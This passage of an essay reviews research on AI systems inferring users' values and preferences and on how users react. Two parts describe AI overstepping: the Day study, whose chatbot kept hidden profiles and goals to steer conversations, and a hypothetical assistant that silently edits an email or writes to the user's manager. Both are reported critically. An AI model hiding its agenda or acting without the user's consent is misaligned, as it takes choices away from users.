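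A predictor could still relieve relatives. Earp and colleagues note that relatives may agonise over being solely responsible for the decision. The French parents whose doctors decided to withdraw their babies' life support were mostly grateful, so some relatives might welcome a prediction that made them feel less alone in deciding. Others might give the prediction too much authority, as people did with the sensor that supposedly measured their emotions.

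### Whether a correct prediction can stand in for a choice

Critics object that even a correct prediction may fail to respect a patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, for example, argues that a patient's own values should guide treatment decisions, and that correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status can't replace them. Suppose a model predicts from a man's age and education that he would refuse dialysis. The prediction might be correct, but he would have refused because he wanted to spend his last months at home, and the model had no information about that.

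The personalised predictor partly answers this objection, since it would use evidence about the man himself. If he had often written that he wanted to die at home, the model could base its prediction on that. But a language model can also pick up the correlations that critics object to, and personal data doesn't guarantee that the model will reach the right answer for the man's own reasons.

A deeper version of the objection applies even if the model predicts both the answer and the reasons correctly. Deciding is something a person does, and nobody can do it for them by predicting the result. If a neighbour correctly guesses how a man would vote and fills in his ballot, the man has not voted. Mr Smith's wife was right that he liked golf, but her order still took away his choice of how to spend the afternoon.

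The obvious reply is that an unconscious patient, unlike Mr Smith, can't choose. Somebody else has to decide, and a wife's guess about her husband's wishes isn't his choice either. The predictor should therefore be compared with the relative. If substituted judgement respects patients by doing what they would have chosen, a more accurate answer should respect them more. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* concedes that some of the critics' concerns have weight but argues that they don't justify abandoning the predictor.

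This reply works only if accuracy is all that patients want from whoever decides for them. A man might prefer his wife to decide, even knowing that she would be wrong more often than the predictor, because he trusts her or thinks the decision should belong to the family. Overruling her with a more accurate prediction of the treatment he would have chosen would then go against something he valued.

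Asking people while they can still speak would avoid some of this problem. They could say whether they want a predictor used at all, and whether it should advise their relatives or overrule them. They could also review and correct its predictions, as Instagram users can edit their lists of interests. A prediction that someone had read, thought about and signed would be much like an advance directive, and following it would mean following a choice they had made.

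## ChatGPT users shown what their chats imply about them

Unlike patients who can no longer communicate, ChatGPT users can check what a model has concluded from their old messages, if somebody shows them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history and lists what it implies about them, then asked 18 regular users to judge the results. Earlier experiments used random profiles, but these inferences came from the participants' own data, so many were probably right.

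### Remembered facts and inferences

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish inferences from memories. A memory is something the user has said, stored word for word or in paraphrase. A screenshot in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows a user telling ChatGPT that they prefer work-life balance, and ChatGPT saving "User prefers work-life balance". This is a stated preference, but it would be an inferred one if ChatGPT had concluded it from the user's repeated requests for help getting out of weekend shifts.

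An inference can be wrong even when all the facts behind it are right. It can also reveal something the user left out. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model could make a plausible guess at all three.

Users have limited control over what ChatGPT remembers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer system that combines information from many past chats in the background and shows users a summary. The summary could easily include conclusions the user never stated.

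### Two inferences for every message

Participants exported their ChatGPT histories and uploaded them to the tool. It took up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations, and up to four of the person's own messages from the beginning and end of each. A small language model extracted factual observations from these messages, and the tool looked up related observations from other conversations. A stronger model then proposed inferences and gave each one a confidence rating and a sensitivity score. The tool also merged duplicates.

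In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a sick note, mentions waking up with a fever again, and says she can still send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

The average participant's 208 messages produced 554 observations and 411 inferences, too many to rate in one session. The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. After browsing for about 15 minutes, participants picked one inference from each category that stood out to them. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category, for a total of twelve per person. One person's history yielded only one inference about relationships, so the total across all participants was 215 instead of 216.

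These 215 are about 3% of the tool's inferences, and they aren't a random sample. Half had caught someone's attention, and the other half were those the model predicted would be most private. This selection probably makes the tool look more disturbing than a random sample would.

### Accuracy and discomfort

Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement with six statements about each inference. They gave 77.2% of the inferences a 4 or 5 for accuracy. Their average comfort with the system having made the inference was 3.97.

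In a mood questionnaire afterwards, participants rated themselves 4.33 out of 5 for interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.50 for irritable. Irritation is part of the standard measure of reactance, so the low irritability rating is mild evidence that they felt little reactance. One participant said the tool was "almost like a journal" and showed patterns they hadn't noticed when reading their own chats.

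Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, rating their comfort 1 or 2. One woman read about how she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. It brought back memories of that time, and she was startled by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

Participants were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate (9%) and with 22 they rated low in accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues don't give the cut-off for low accuracy. If it was a rating of 1 or 2, participants were uncomfortable with 22 of about 34 such inferences (65%). If neutral ratings also counted as low, they were uncomfortable with 22 of 49 (45%). Participants were therefore roughly five to seven times as likely to be uncomfortable with an inference they rated low in accuracy as with one they considered accurate.

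This fits Swann's self-verification theory, but people may also deny that an inference is accurate because they dislike it. That can't explain all 22 cases, because some of the mistakes were obvious. The tool gave one participant somebody else's name. Another participant had pasted a job advertisement into ChatGPT, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them.

Accurate inferences were much less likely to cause discomfort, but they still made up 15 of these 37 uncomfortable cases because most of the inferences were accurate.

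### Surprise

Discomfort also depended on whether the inference felt intrusive and whether people had expected it.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Lowest on both | 82 | 4.82 |

Intrusiveness is linked to discomfort almost by definition, since someone who agrees that an inference "feels like a violation of my personal boundaries" is unlikely to be comfortable with it. The link with surprise is more informative. Among the intrusive inferences, the surprising ones scored 1.43 points lower for comfort, and in a statistical model that included both ratings, each was independently linked to discomfort.

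When the tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected her conversations to reveal it. Fifteen of the 18 participants raised similar concerns about how the system could have inferred something or what else it might infer.

People interviewed about ChatGPT's real memory had similar reactions. In *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026), most of the 20 interviewees were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them. This kind of surprise should fade as people learn what chatbots can infer, but reactance may not, because someone who expects to be told what they want can still resent it.

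### Right but unwelcome

Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences (14%) weren't worth the system having. In the interviews, 17 of the 18 participants described at least one inference that went too far in this way, and Monteiro and colleagues identified three reasons.

Twelve people objected that an inference came from a part of their life they wanted to keep separate from ChatGPT. One used it mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the information. A woman who agreed with an inference about how she plans things still asked why the system would want to know it. Five found the subject too sensitive. One of them felt that an inference linking legal records to gender identity was a slight violation, particularly in the current political climate. Another didn't want anyone to learn about unpublished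 research.

None of these people complained that an inference limited what they could do. The woman with the planning habits, for example, could go on planning or stop. Her objection resembles that of the students in White's study, who disliked marketing emails that mentioned correct personal details for no apparent reason. In the sensitive cases, people's discomfort seems to be about privacy.

Other studies found similar objections to remembered facts. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had 20 people build a personal website using their own ChatGPT accounts and then privately read what ChatGPT had saved about them. Six had no saved memories. The other 14 generally found theirs accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single conversation that hadn't meant much. They worried more about privacy and whether ChatGPT should keep the information than about accuracy.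 One decided to delete a saved date of birth. Another was happy for ChatGPT to remember a coding project but not personal details: "I want it to feel like a machine".

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also report that users generally accept a chatbot remembering harmless information that helps with later tasks, but keep sensitive matters to themselves (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025).

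People can only object to an inference they notice. In a separate experiment, Entezami and Endres had two language models generate 800 websites for imaginary users, changing only the user's name and age. Personal sites for older men tended to list woodworking and home repair as skills, while those for older women tended to list knitting. When the 20 real users discussed their own sites, 13 said ChatGPT had personalised its responses, but all their examples were about content. Nobody mentioned the design or the code, although the experiment had found that a user's age and gender could affect both.

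Users also care how a chatbot brings up what it knows. People interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, distinguished between a companion that uses a remembered detail and one that announces that it remembers. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted a list of memories that users could edit.

### Correcting some inferences and restricting others

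Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences. The tool had inferred a regular habit from one woman's single request, and she wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong." When an inference was right but private, people often accepted that it existed but wanted to restrict who could use it. Some wanted inferences to expire once the task that produced them was over.

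The tool linked every inference to the messages behind it, which helped people decide what to do. For example, someone who can see that the system inferred an interest in acting from brainstorming for a business course knows that it misread the context.

ChatGPT's controls cover part of this. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can correct the summary of what ChatGPT remembers or select "Don't mention this again". The second option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but it doesn't delete the chat the information came from. Users also can't correct inferences they don't see, and the summary can leave out things that ChatGPT draws on.

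Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference.

| Type of inference | The AI company improving future conversations | Advertisers choosing relevant ads | Outside tools acting on the user's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants most concerned about privacy gave the AI company an average of 3.56. People reasoned that they had chosen to deal with this company and got something in return, unlike with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit their weaknesses, such as a health problem or trouble managing time.

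Participants' ratings of an inference's accuracy did not reliably predict their comfort with any of the three uses once the researchers took the other ratings into account. People were more comfortable with the AI company using an inference if they thought it was useful for the system to know, and less comfortable with all three uses if it felt intrusive. Surprise reduced their comfort only with use by advertisers and outside tools. But people tended to rate accurate inferences as useful too, so with only 18 participants, the statistical model may not have separated the effects of accuracy and usefulness well.

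Each question also combined a recipient with a purpose, so it isn't clear whether people minded who received the information or what it was used for. The difference matters because ChatGPT now carries ads. OpenAI says that past chats and memory can influence which ads a user sees, but that advertisers receive only total views and clicks. That should satisfy someone who doesn't want advertisers to see the inference, but not someone who doesn't want anybody to use it to sell them things.

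Outside tools come closest to threatening a freedom, because a tool that sends an email or books an appointment based on an inference makes a choice for the user. Users were least comfortable with this use, and some wanted to approve each action first. They may have wanted to make the decision themselves, or just expected the tool to make mistakes. About half of the users found the idea of such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

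### Little freedom to threaten

Monteiro and colleagues' tool only described people, without recommending anything, predicting a particular choice or acting on what it had inferred. Participants could skip any inference or keep it from the researchers. Like the students who expected a random granola bar, they had no decision to defend, so they may have had little reason for reactance. An inference that someone wants to change careers might be much less welcome if ChatGPT acted on it, for example by starting to draft a resignation letter.

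The participants had also volunteered to upload their chats and see the results, so they had effectively asked for the inferences. People who dislike the idea of a chatbot analysing them were probably less likely to take part. All 18 participants lived in the United States, and 15 used language models every day. Each person rated about a dozen inferences, so a few sensitive people could have given most of the 15 ratings of accurate but uncomfortable.

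Only the participants judged how accurate the inferences were. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) shows that such ratings may reveal little. People rated personality profiles based on a conversation with a chatbot about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, much the same as profiles from a standard questionnaire. Forer's students rated their personality sketches at least as highly, though they had all received the same one. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' inferences were too specific to fit everyone, but "perseverance under strain" would flatter most people. Mixing in inferences from other people's chats, as Deezer's researchers did with descriptions of musical taste, would have shown how much this affected the ratings.

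### Disagreeing with a profile

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), 20 employees of one large organisation each rated 92 statements about how they communicate at work, such as "I like to talk a lot," before seeing a language model's ratings of them. The model rated the same statements using 90 days of each person's work messages and meeting transcripts. The two ratings matched exactly 24% of the time and differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale.

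Participants then compared their own ratings with the model's and saw excerpts that supported the model's ratings. The researchers classified 411 of these comparisons. In 141, the participant and the model agreed. In 142, the participant rejected the model's rating. In 42, the participant settled on a rating in between, and in 31, the participant adopted the model's rating. The remaining 55 were unclear. When people disagreed with the model and reached a decision, they kept their own view about two-thirds of the time.

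Most of this seems to be plain disagreement, since participants explained what the model had missed or why it had misunderstood a term. Some of those who changed their minds had good reason to, because the excerpts reminded them of things they had done. One had said they didn't make people laugh much, but the transcripts showed otherwise.

Others decided that they had been too hard on themselves. That conclusion is harder to assess because the model tended to overrate desirable traits. On average, it rated how precisely people communicate 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves. Someone who raises their rating to match may have learned something from the excerpts or may have accepted a compliment, which would be over-acceptance.

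### A chatbot with hidden goals

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people chatted with a chatbot called Day over several weeks. Day kept a psychological profile of each person and a list of goals for future conversations, neither of which the person could see. One profile described deep-seated guilt and a habit of putting others first. The goals for that person included exploring where the guilt came from.

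Some participants resisted Day before they knew any of this. Half said it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions. One woman ignored its questions and asked her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him." This looks more like reactance than anything in Monteiro and colleagues' study, since she was trying to regain control of the conversation. But she was reacting to persistent questions and hadn't yet read Day's description of her.

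At the end, the researchers showed participants their profiles and Day's goals. All 22 saw their earlier conversations differently. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another liked the design because it made Day less dull to talk to. The woman who had ignored Day's questions said it didn't matter, because nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one.

Some also realised that Day had understood them less well than they thought. One person believed Day had learned not to ask deeper questions, but the researchers had set it to keep changing the subject with everyone during that period. The writers who trusted Springer and colleagues' random mood meter made a similar mistake.

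After seeing how Day worked, 12 of the 22 wanted to set limits on it, for example by telling it to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". These requests were about Day's behavior, not the accuracy of its profile. Someone can agree that she feels guilty and still object to a chatbot that plans its next conversation around her guilt. But the researchers revealed the profiles and goals in the same session, so it is hard to tell how people would have responded to the profiles alone.

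## A chatbot's portrait of its users' values

Nineteen of the people who chatted with Day also took part in a second study, along with one newcomer. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) used these 20 people's chats to infer what they cared about in life, then showed them the results in two-hour interviews. A person's values can't be looked up like a job or a birthday, so the researchers compared the inferences with a questionnaire the participants had filled in.

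### Nineteen values and 57 statements

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as broad goals that guide people across many situations and that each person ranks differently. His current theory arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides compete. Someone who values tradition highly, for example, will probably value novelty less. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that the 19 values form four larger groups.

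| Group | Some of its values | A statement from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, stimulation | "It is important to her to form her views independently." |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, wealth, power over others | "It is important to her to be wealthy." |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, following rules | "It is important to her that her country is secure and stable." |
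| Self-transcendence | Caring for friends and family, equality, nature | "It is important to her to care for nature." |

The questionnaire has 57 statements, three for each value. Each statement describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people give almost everything a high rating, so researchers subtract each person's overall average from their score for each value. A woman whose three answers about national security average 5 gets a final score of +1 if her overall average is 4, but −0.2 if it is 5.2. The final score therefore measures how much she cares about security compared with her other values.

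### A map of a month's conversation

On average, participants had 8.5 sessions with Day and sent it 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. Day's basic instructions were to act like a curious friend and did not mention values, so Yun and colleagues treat the chats as casual conversation. However, a second language model wrote Day's hidden profiles and goals, and one version of its instructions told it to work out the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats may therefore have revealed more than small talk usually does.

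At the interview, participants first explored a map of the topics they had discussed, sorted into six areas of life such as work, people and leisure. Clicking a topic showed the messages it came from. Eighteen of the 20 agreed the map was accurate. One participant was struck by seeing herself "from not inside of my head", and another said the map's depth made her feel exposed. A third pointed out that if she kept telling someone about her job, they would know only about her job.

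Fourteen participants said that seeing an AI analyse their conversations did not make them uneasy, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to profile people's values. Monteiro and colleagues' participants similarly distinguished between an inference and how someone might use it.

### Answers in the user's voice

Participants then read four answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them. Two questions were the same for everyone: one about wealth and what rich people owe society, and one about whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom. The other three were questions participants had said they would ask a possible friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

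A language model wrote all the answers, each from different information. Participants didn't know which answer was which until they had rated them all.

| What the answer was based on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
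| The opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The ratings run from 1 to 6. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes the 4.83 as "77% alignment". That figure is the average rating converted to a percentage, not how often the model was right. By the same conversion, the answers based on random scores reach 54%.

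The low ratings for the opposite answers are weak evidence that the model captured anyone's values, because some of these answers were unattractive. In one, the speaker dismissed the question of what wealthy people owe society, and most people would probably say that this isn't like them. The answers based on random scores are a better comparison, because participants often found them pleasant but generic. The answers based on chats were rated more than a point higher than these, so they captured something individual.

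The ratings partly reflected style, because participants rated content and tone together. Several recognised their own phrases, or details such as a fear of heights, in the answers based on their conversations. The answers based on the questionnaire lacked this material but were rated almost as highly. The questionnaire's 19 numbers seem to have been about as useful as a month of conversation for predicting someone's opinion on wealth.

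### Two charts of the same person

In the last part of the study, a language model answered all 57 questionnaire items as if it were the participant, using only the chats. The researchers turned its answers into a chart of the 19 values and compared it with the one from the participant's own answers. The two sets of value scores correlated moderately, at about 0.58. On average, 30.1% of the model's answers matched the participant's exactly, and 63.6% were within one point.

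These figures are less impressive than they sound. On a six-point scale, a random guess would match a person's answer exactly about 17% of the time and come within one point up to half the time. Always guessing 5 could do much better if most people rate most values highly. The correlation has a similar weakness. The participants were about 23 on average, so a model that guessed how a typical young person ranks the values would get some of the ranking right for most of them.

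Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for independent thought, and averaged about 0.25 over the 19 values. For independent thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time. Presumably almost everyone rated this value highly and so did the model, which made its answers nearly right without telling one person from another. (The percentages for single values imply 21 people, although the study had 20 participants, so there may be a mistake in the data.)

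Participants compared the two charts without knowing which was which and picked the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the model's. One of the five later realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she might give stronger answers on a second attempt. A third said the model had done best on the items he had found most ambiguous.

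### What people rejected

After the researchers revealed which chart was which, participants could read the model's reason for each of its 57 answers. Many of their objections were that the evidence was thin. The model inferred that one man did not care much about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had rated this item 5, and he called the reasoning "super forced".

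Other participants thought the model had exaggerated something real. One man liked asking Day probing questions to get a reaction, and the model gave him 5 out of 6 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants. He had given himself a 2. A woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model rated avoiding shame as extremely important to her, a 6, with 95% confidence. She had given herself a 3 because she didn't much care what other people thought of her. The model had treated her private shame as fear for her public image.

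The model also missed things that depended on culture. Overall, it overestimated how much participants cared about autonomy and underestimated how much they cared about tradition, which is a serious bias in a group with 15 cultural identities. Yun and colleagues suspect the bias came from the model's training data. An Italian speaker found slang in the written answers that she would never use. The questionnaire had cultural problems too. One woman hesitated over the statement about a "secure and stable" country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

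The researchers didn't measure reactance, and these objections show little sign of it. Participants mostly disagreed with claims they thought were false, and they explained what the model had gotten wrong. None of the people described here complained that a score limited what they could do or become.

### What people took as discoveries

People were impressed when the model connected things they had never connected themselves. One man had never discussed national security with Day, but he had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school. From these the model inferred that he cared about his country's stability, though not fanatically, and gave him a 5. He had given the same answer, and he praised the model for distinguishing his concern from "mindless flag-waving".

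Others learned something from a score they disagreed with. One woman had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, but the model gave her a 2. She still said that she cared a lot, but she accepted that she did little about it. Both scores could be right, because hers described a value she endorsed and the model's was closer to a description of her behaviour.

A doctoral student made a less comfortable discovery about money. He said his wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat", although he had been telling himself he was doing a PhD for other reasons. He thought the model had sometimes captured his real position better than his questionnaire had. He may have been right, but he also deferred to the model on a question where it had almost no information.

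### Doubting one's own answer

The same student had rated the statement about a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2, explaining in his voice that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

Never mentioning something is weak evidence of not valuing it. People who live in a safe country may care a great deal about its safety but rarely think about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people who value national security would mention it during a month of chatting about work and hobbies, compared with 10% of people who don't. If someone is equally likely to belong to either group and never mentions it that month, the probability that they value it is (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 44%. This small drop from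 50% doesn't justify lowering a rating from 5 to 2.

In this man's case the silence meant even less, because he had sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study. The researchers had also instructed the model to score every item, so it could report low confidence but could not leave an item blank when the chats contained no evidence.

The explanation seems to have swayed him. Earlier, when he compared the two charts without labels or reasons, he had preferred his own. The explanation was fluent and written in the first person. It was also true that he didn't think about the subject much, but the questionnaire didn't cover how often he thought about it.

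His response was over-acceptance, the opposite failure from reactance. He moved towards an inference that had little to support it, whereas reactance would have pushed him away even from a correct one. He resembles the people in the choice blindness experiments who defended choices they had never made, except that nobody had deceived him, and his own answer was on the screen beside the model's. A company that looked only for complaints would count his response as a success.

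In their follow-up, Yun and colleagues describe a two-way relationship between a user and a model of the user's values, in which the AI infers and presents the values and users "interpret, accept, revise, or reject" the result. The student started revising his view of himself to fit the model, a response this description leaves out. Yun and colleagues report that other participants also changed how they understood themselves on the spot because the explanations were so persuasive. The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and add that several people noticed it in themselves as it happened.

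Neither paper reports how many people changed their minds or whether the changes lasted beyond the interview. The follow-up calls for a study of at least a year to find out whether people who see themselves through an AI settle on a stable view or drift into an echo chamber.

### When the model and the user disagree

The student's first answer may not have been correct. Yun and colleagues use the questionnaire as a baseline, but it too can measure values wrongly. People misread items, and they may describe the person they would like to be. The student suggested that the model might have picked up what he really believed rather than what he wanted. A gap between his answer and the model's could mean that he was deceiving himself, that the model lacked evidence, or that the two were answering slightly different questions.

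Researchers often check whether someone's answers to the three statements about a value are consistent. The model did about as well as the participants on this test, and better for eight of the values, but consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that mistakenly rates someone as indifferent to nature can do so in all three answers.

People's answers can also change within minutes. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, 200 American adults read real dilemmas and wrote advice for the people facing them, completing a version of the same questionnaire each time. Before writing about the second dilemma, some discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything and had not mentioned any values to them.

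Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points towards values that concern a person's own interests, mainly those in the self-enhancement group. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted. So if someone fills in a values questionnaire just after talking to a chatbot, the conversation could cause part of any disagreement between their answers and the chatbot's inferences.

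Asking people which portrait looks right is not a reliable test of accuracy. The 33 people in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* thought a chatbot's profile of them was about as accurate as a questionnaire's. But the two results correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait, so the two methods must have given many people noticeably different scores. Those who found one profile accurate also tended to find the other accurate, so they seem to have been willing to recognise themselves in a range of portraits.

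A better test would compare both versions with the person's later behaviour, such as how they spend money or vote. Even this would show only which version predicts behaviour better. The woman who cares about nature but does little for it might describe her values correctly, yet her version might predict her behaviour less well than the model's.

### Values drawn out by interview

A chatbot can ask people about their values instead of guessing from what they happen to mention. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Participants picked one of three situations, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot whether to have an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider when it replied.

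Many people start with a slogan or a rule, so the interviewer asked what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. If they couldn't say, it asked for a story from their own life or about someone they admired. It then checked that they valued these things for their own sake and wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to. A card about honesty, for instance, might list chances to admit the limits of one's knowledge. People could edit the card until they were satisfied.

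About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Participants whose first messages were more ideological were just as likely as the others to think the values they had submitted expressed what they cared about.

These people had more protection against a wrong inference than Day's users did. They knew the interview was about their values, they supplied the evidence on purpose, and they could change the card's wording before anyone used it. The card also described what they wanted from a chatbot in one situation, which is narrower than a chart of their whole character.

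But the 89.1% measures perceived accuracy. GPT-4 probably writes more elegantly than most people talk, and someone may approve a card because it makes what they said sound nobler. Klingefjord and colleagues did not show anyone a subtly wrong card, so nobody knows how many people would have approved one.

The next step carries a greater risk of persuasion. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers designed the stories to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They admit that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. When participants later saw where their own value had ended up relative to others, 89% thought its position was fair, even if other people had judged a different value wiser. Their acceptance could reflect open-mindedness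 or deference.

Predicting people's later judgements is a harder test than asking for their approval. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model guide 30 people through conversations in which they criticised an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they preferred. A second model then used each person's conversation to evaluate new examples of behaviour. It was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective conversation. Blair and colleagues say that users "construct" their preferences in these conversations, so the conversations may partly create the preferences they are meant to reveal. That isn't necessarily bad, since people often find out what they think by talking, but it makes it harder to tell whether a preference came from the user or the model.

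Another method puts people in situations where they have to act on their values. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) proposes having people play a role-playing game and giving a language model records of their decisions, their own accounts, researchers' notes and a follow-up session. The model, instructed to act as an anthropologist, then describes the person's moral outlook. A game could include a threat to the player's country, so the model wouldn't have to infer the player's view from silence on the subject. But people may do things in a game that they would never do in real life.

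*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a system that takes the user's profile from a version of Schwartz's questionnaire instead of inferring it from conversation. The system adapts a language model's answers to that profile, aiming to reflect the user's priorities without trying to predict their choices. Users would never have to dispute a guess about their values drawn from a conversation, but the system could not detect that they had misread a question.

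## How an assistant can use what it infers about a user's values

An assistant that has inferred a user's values from chats, an interview or a questionnaire can silently adapt its answers, ask the user a question, state its guess along with the evidence, or act on the guess. These four uses differ in how much they threaten the user's freedom, how easily the user can correct a mistake, and how likely they are to steer the user.

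### An email accepting a promotion

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant to write an email accepting a promotion to regional manager, which involves two nights away each week. Over the past six months she has often asked the assistant to help her swap shifts so she could be home for her daughters' bedtime, and she once asked how to get out of a weekend conference. She has never said how she ranks her family against her career, but the assistant infers that time with her children matters more to her.

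| Use of the inference | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Adapts silently | An email that reads, "I'm delighted to accept. Could we agree a limit on overnight travel?", with no explanation of the second sentence |
| Asks a question | A plain acceptance, followed by "Is there anything you'd like to settle before you send this, such as hours or travel?" |
| States a guess | A plain acceptance, followed by "You've often asked me to help you get home for bedtime, and this job means two nights away a week. You may have thought about that already, and I could be reading too much into it." |
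| Acts | "I've told your manager that you need a week to decide, and I've asked about part-time options." |

If an assistant infers what a user values and silently adds a request about travel to her email accepting a job, she is unlikely to feel that her freedom is at risk, because she doesn't know about the inference. She can delete the request, but she can't correct the guess behind it, so her next email may contain a similar one. She might also leave it in, assuming that people normally ask for this when they accept a job, and the assistant would then have steered her into a negotiation she never decided to start.

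The question leaves her free to say no. But it doesn't reveal the guess, so she can't say it's wrong. Questions can also steer people. Most parents would hear "Have you thought about what this will do to your daughters?" as a reproach.

Stating the guess threatens her freedom more, because it comes close to telling her what she is like. It also gives her the best chance to correct a mistake. She might reply that as a manager she will set her own hours and be home for bedtime more often. The assistant would then be right about her values but wrong about what they imply for this job. Seeing the evidence also lets her notice a flaw in it. She asks for help when work and family clash, so her chats contain little about the weeks when they don't.

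The guess can still influence her, just as a fluent explanation influenced the student who came to doubt his own answer about national security. The wording in the table limits this risk by mentioning things she has done, which she can check, and leaving the conclusion to her. A statement like "You value your daughters more than your career" would be harder to check or ignore.

If the assistant writes to the user's manager, it takes part of the decision away from her even if its guess about what she wants is correct, which puts her in Mr Smith's position. She also can't fully undo the message, because her manager now thinks she is hesitating.

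A correct guess about a user's values may not be worth mentioning. Suppose a user is considering a job, and there is an 80% chance that she puts her children first and a 10% chance that she hasn't yet considered how the job would affect them (these numbers are made up). If the two are independent, a remark about her children would be both right and new to her in 8% of such cases. In the other 92%, it would be wrong or would repeat something she had already thought about, and people high in trait reactance tend to be irritated when somebody points out the obvious. An 8% chance may justify the remark when the decision will affect her family for years, but probably not when it concerns one evening of overtime.

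### How a chatbot words a challenge

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied a situation much like the pharmacist's. They asked 158 Americans to imagine they had resolved to change a habit but were about to break the resolution. In one scenario, the person has high blood pressure and has decided to eat better, but plans to have fast food for dinner. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and it replied in one of three styles.

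The direct chatbot told participants what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative, sometimes after saying it respected their choice. The third seemed to let a criticism slip out, then hesitated and offered something milder. Each participant went through two scenarios, and the researchers sorted the 316 answers about how the reply had affected participants' plans.

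| Style | Anger (1 to 7) | Threat to freedom (1 to 7) | Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | Would change the plan | Plan unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% | 52% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% | 27% |
| Apparent slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% | 40% |

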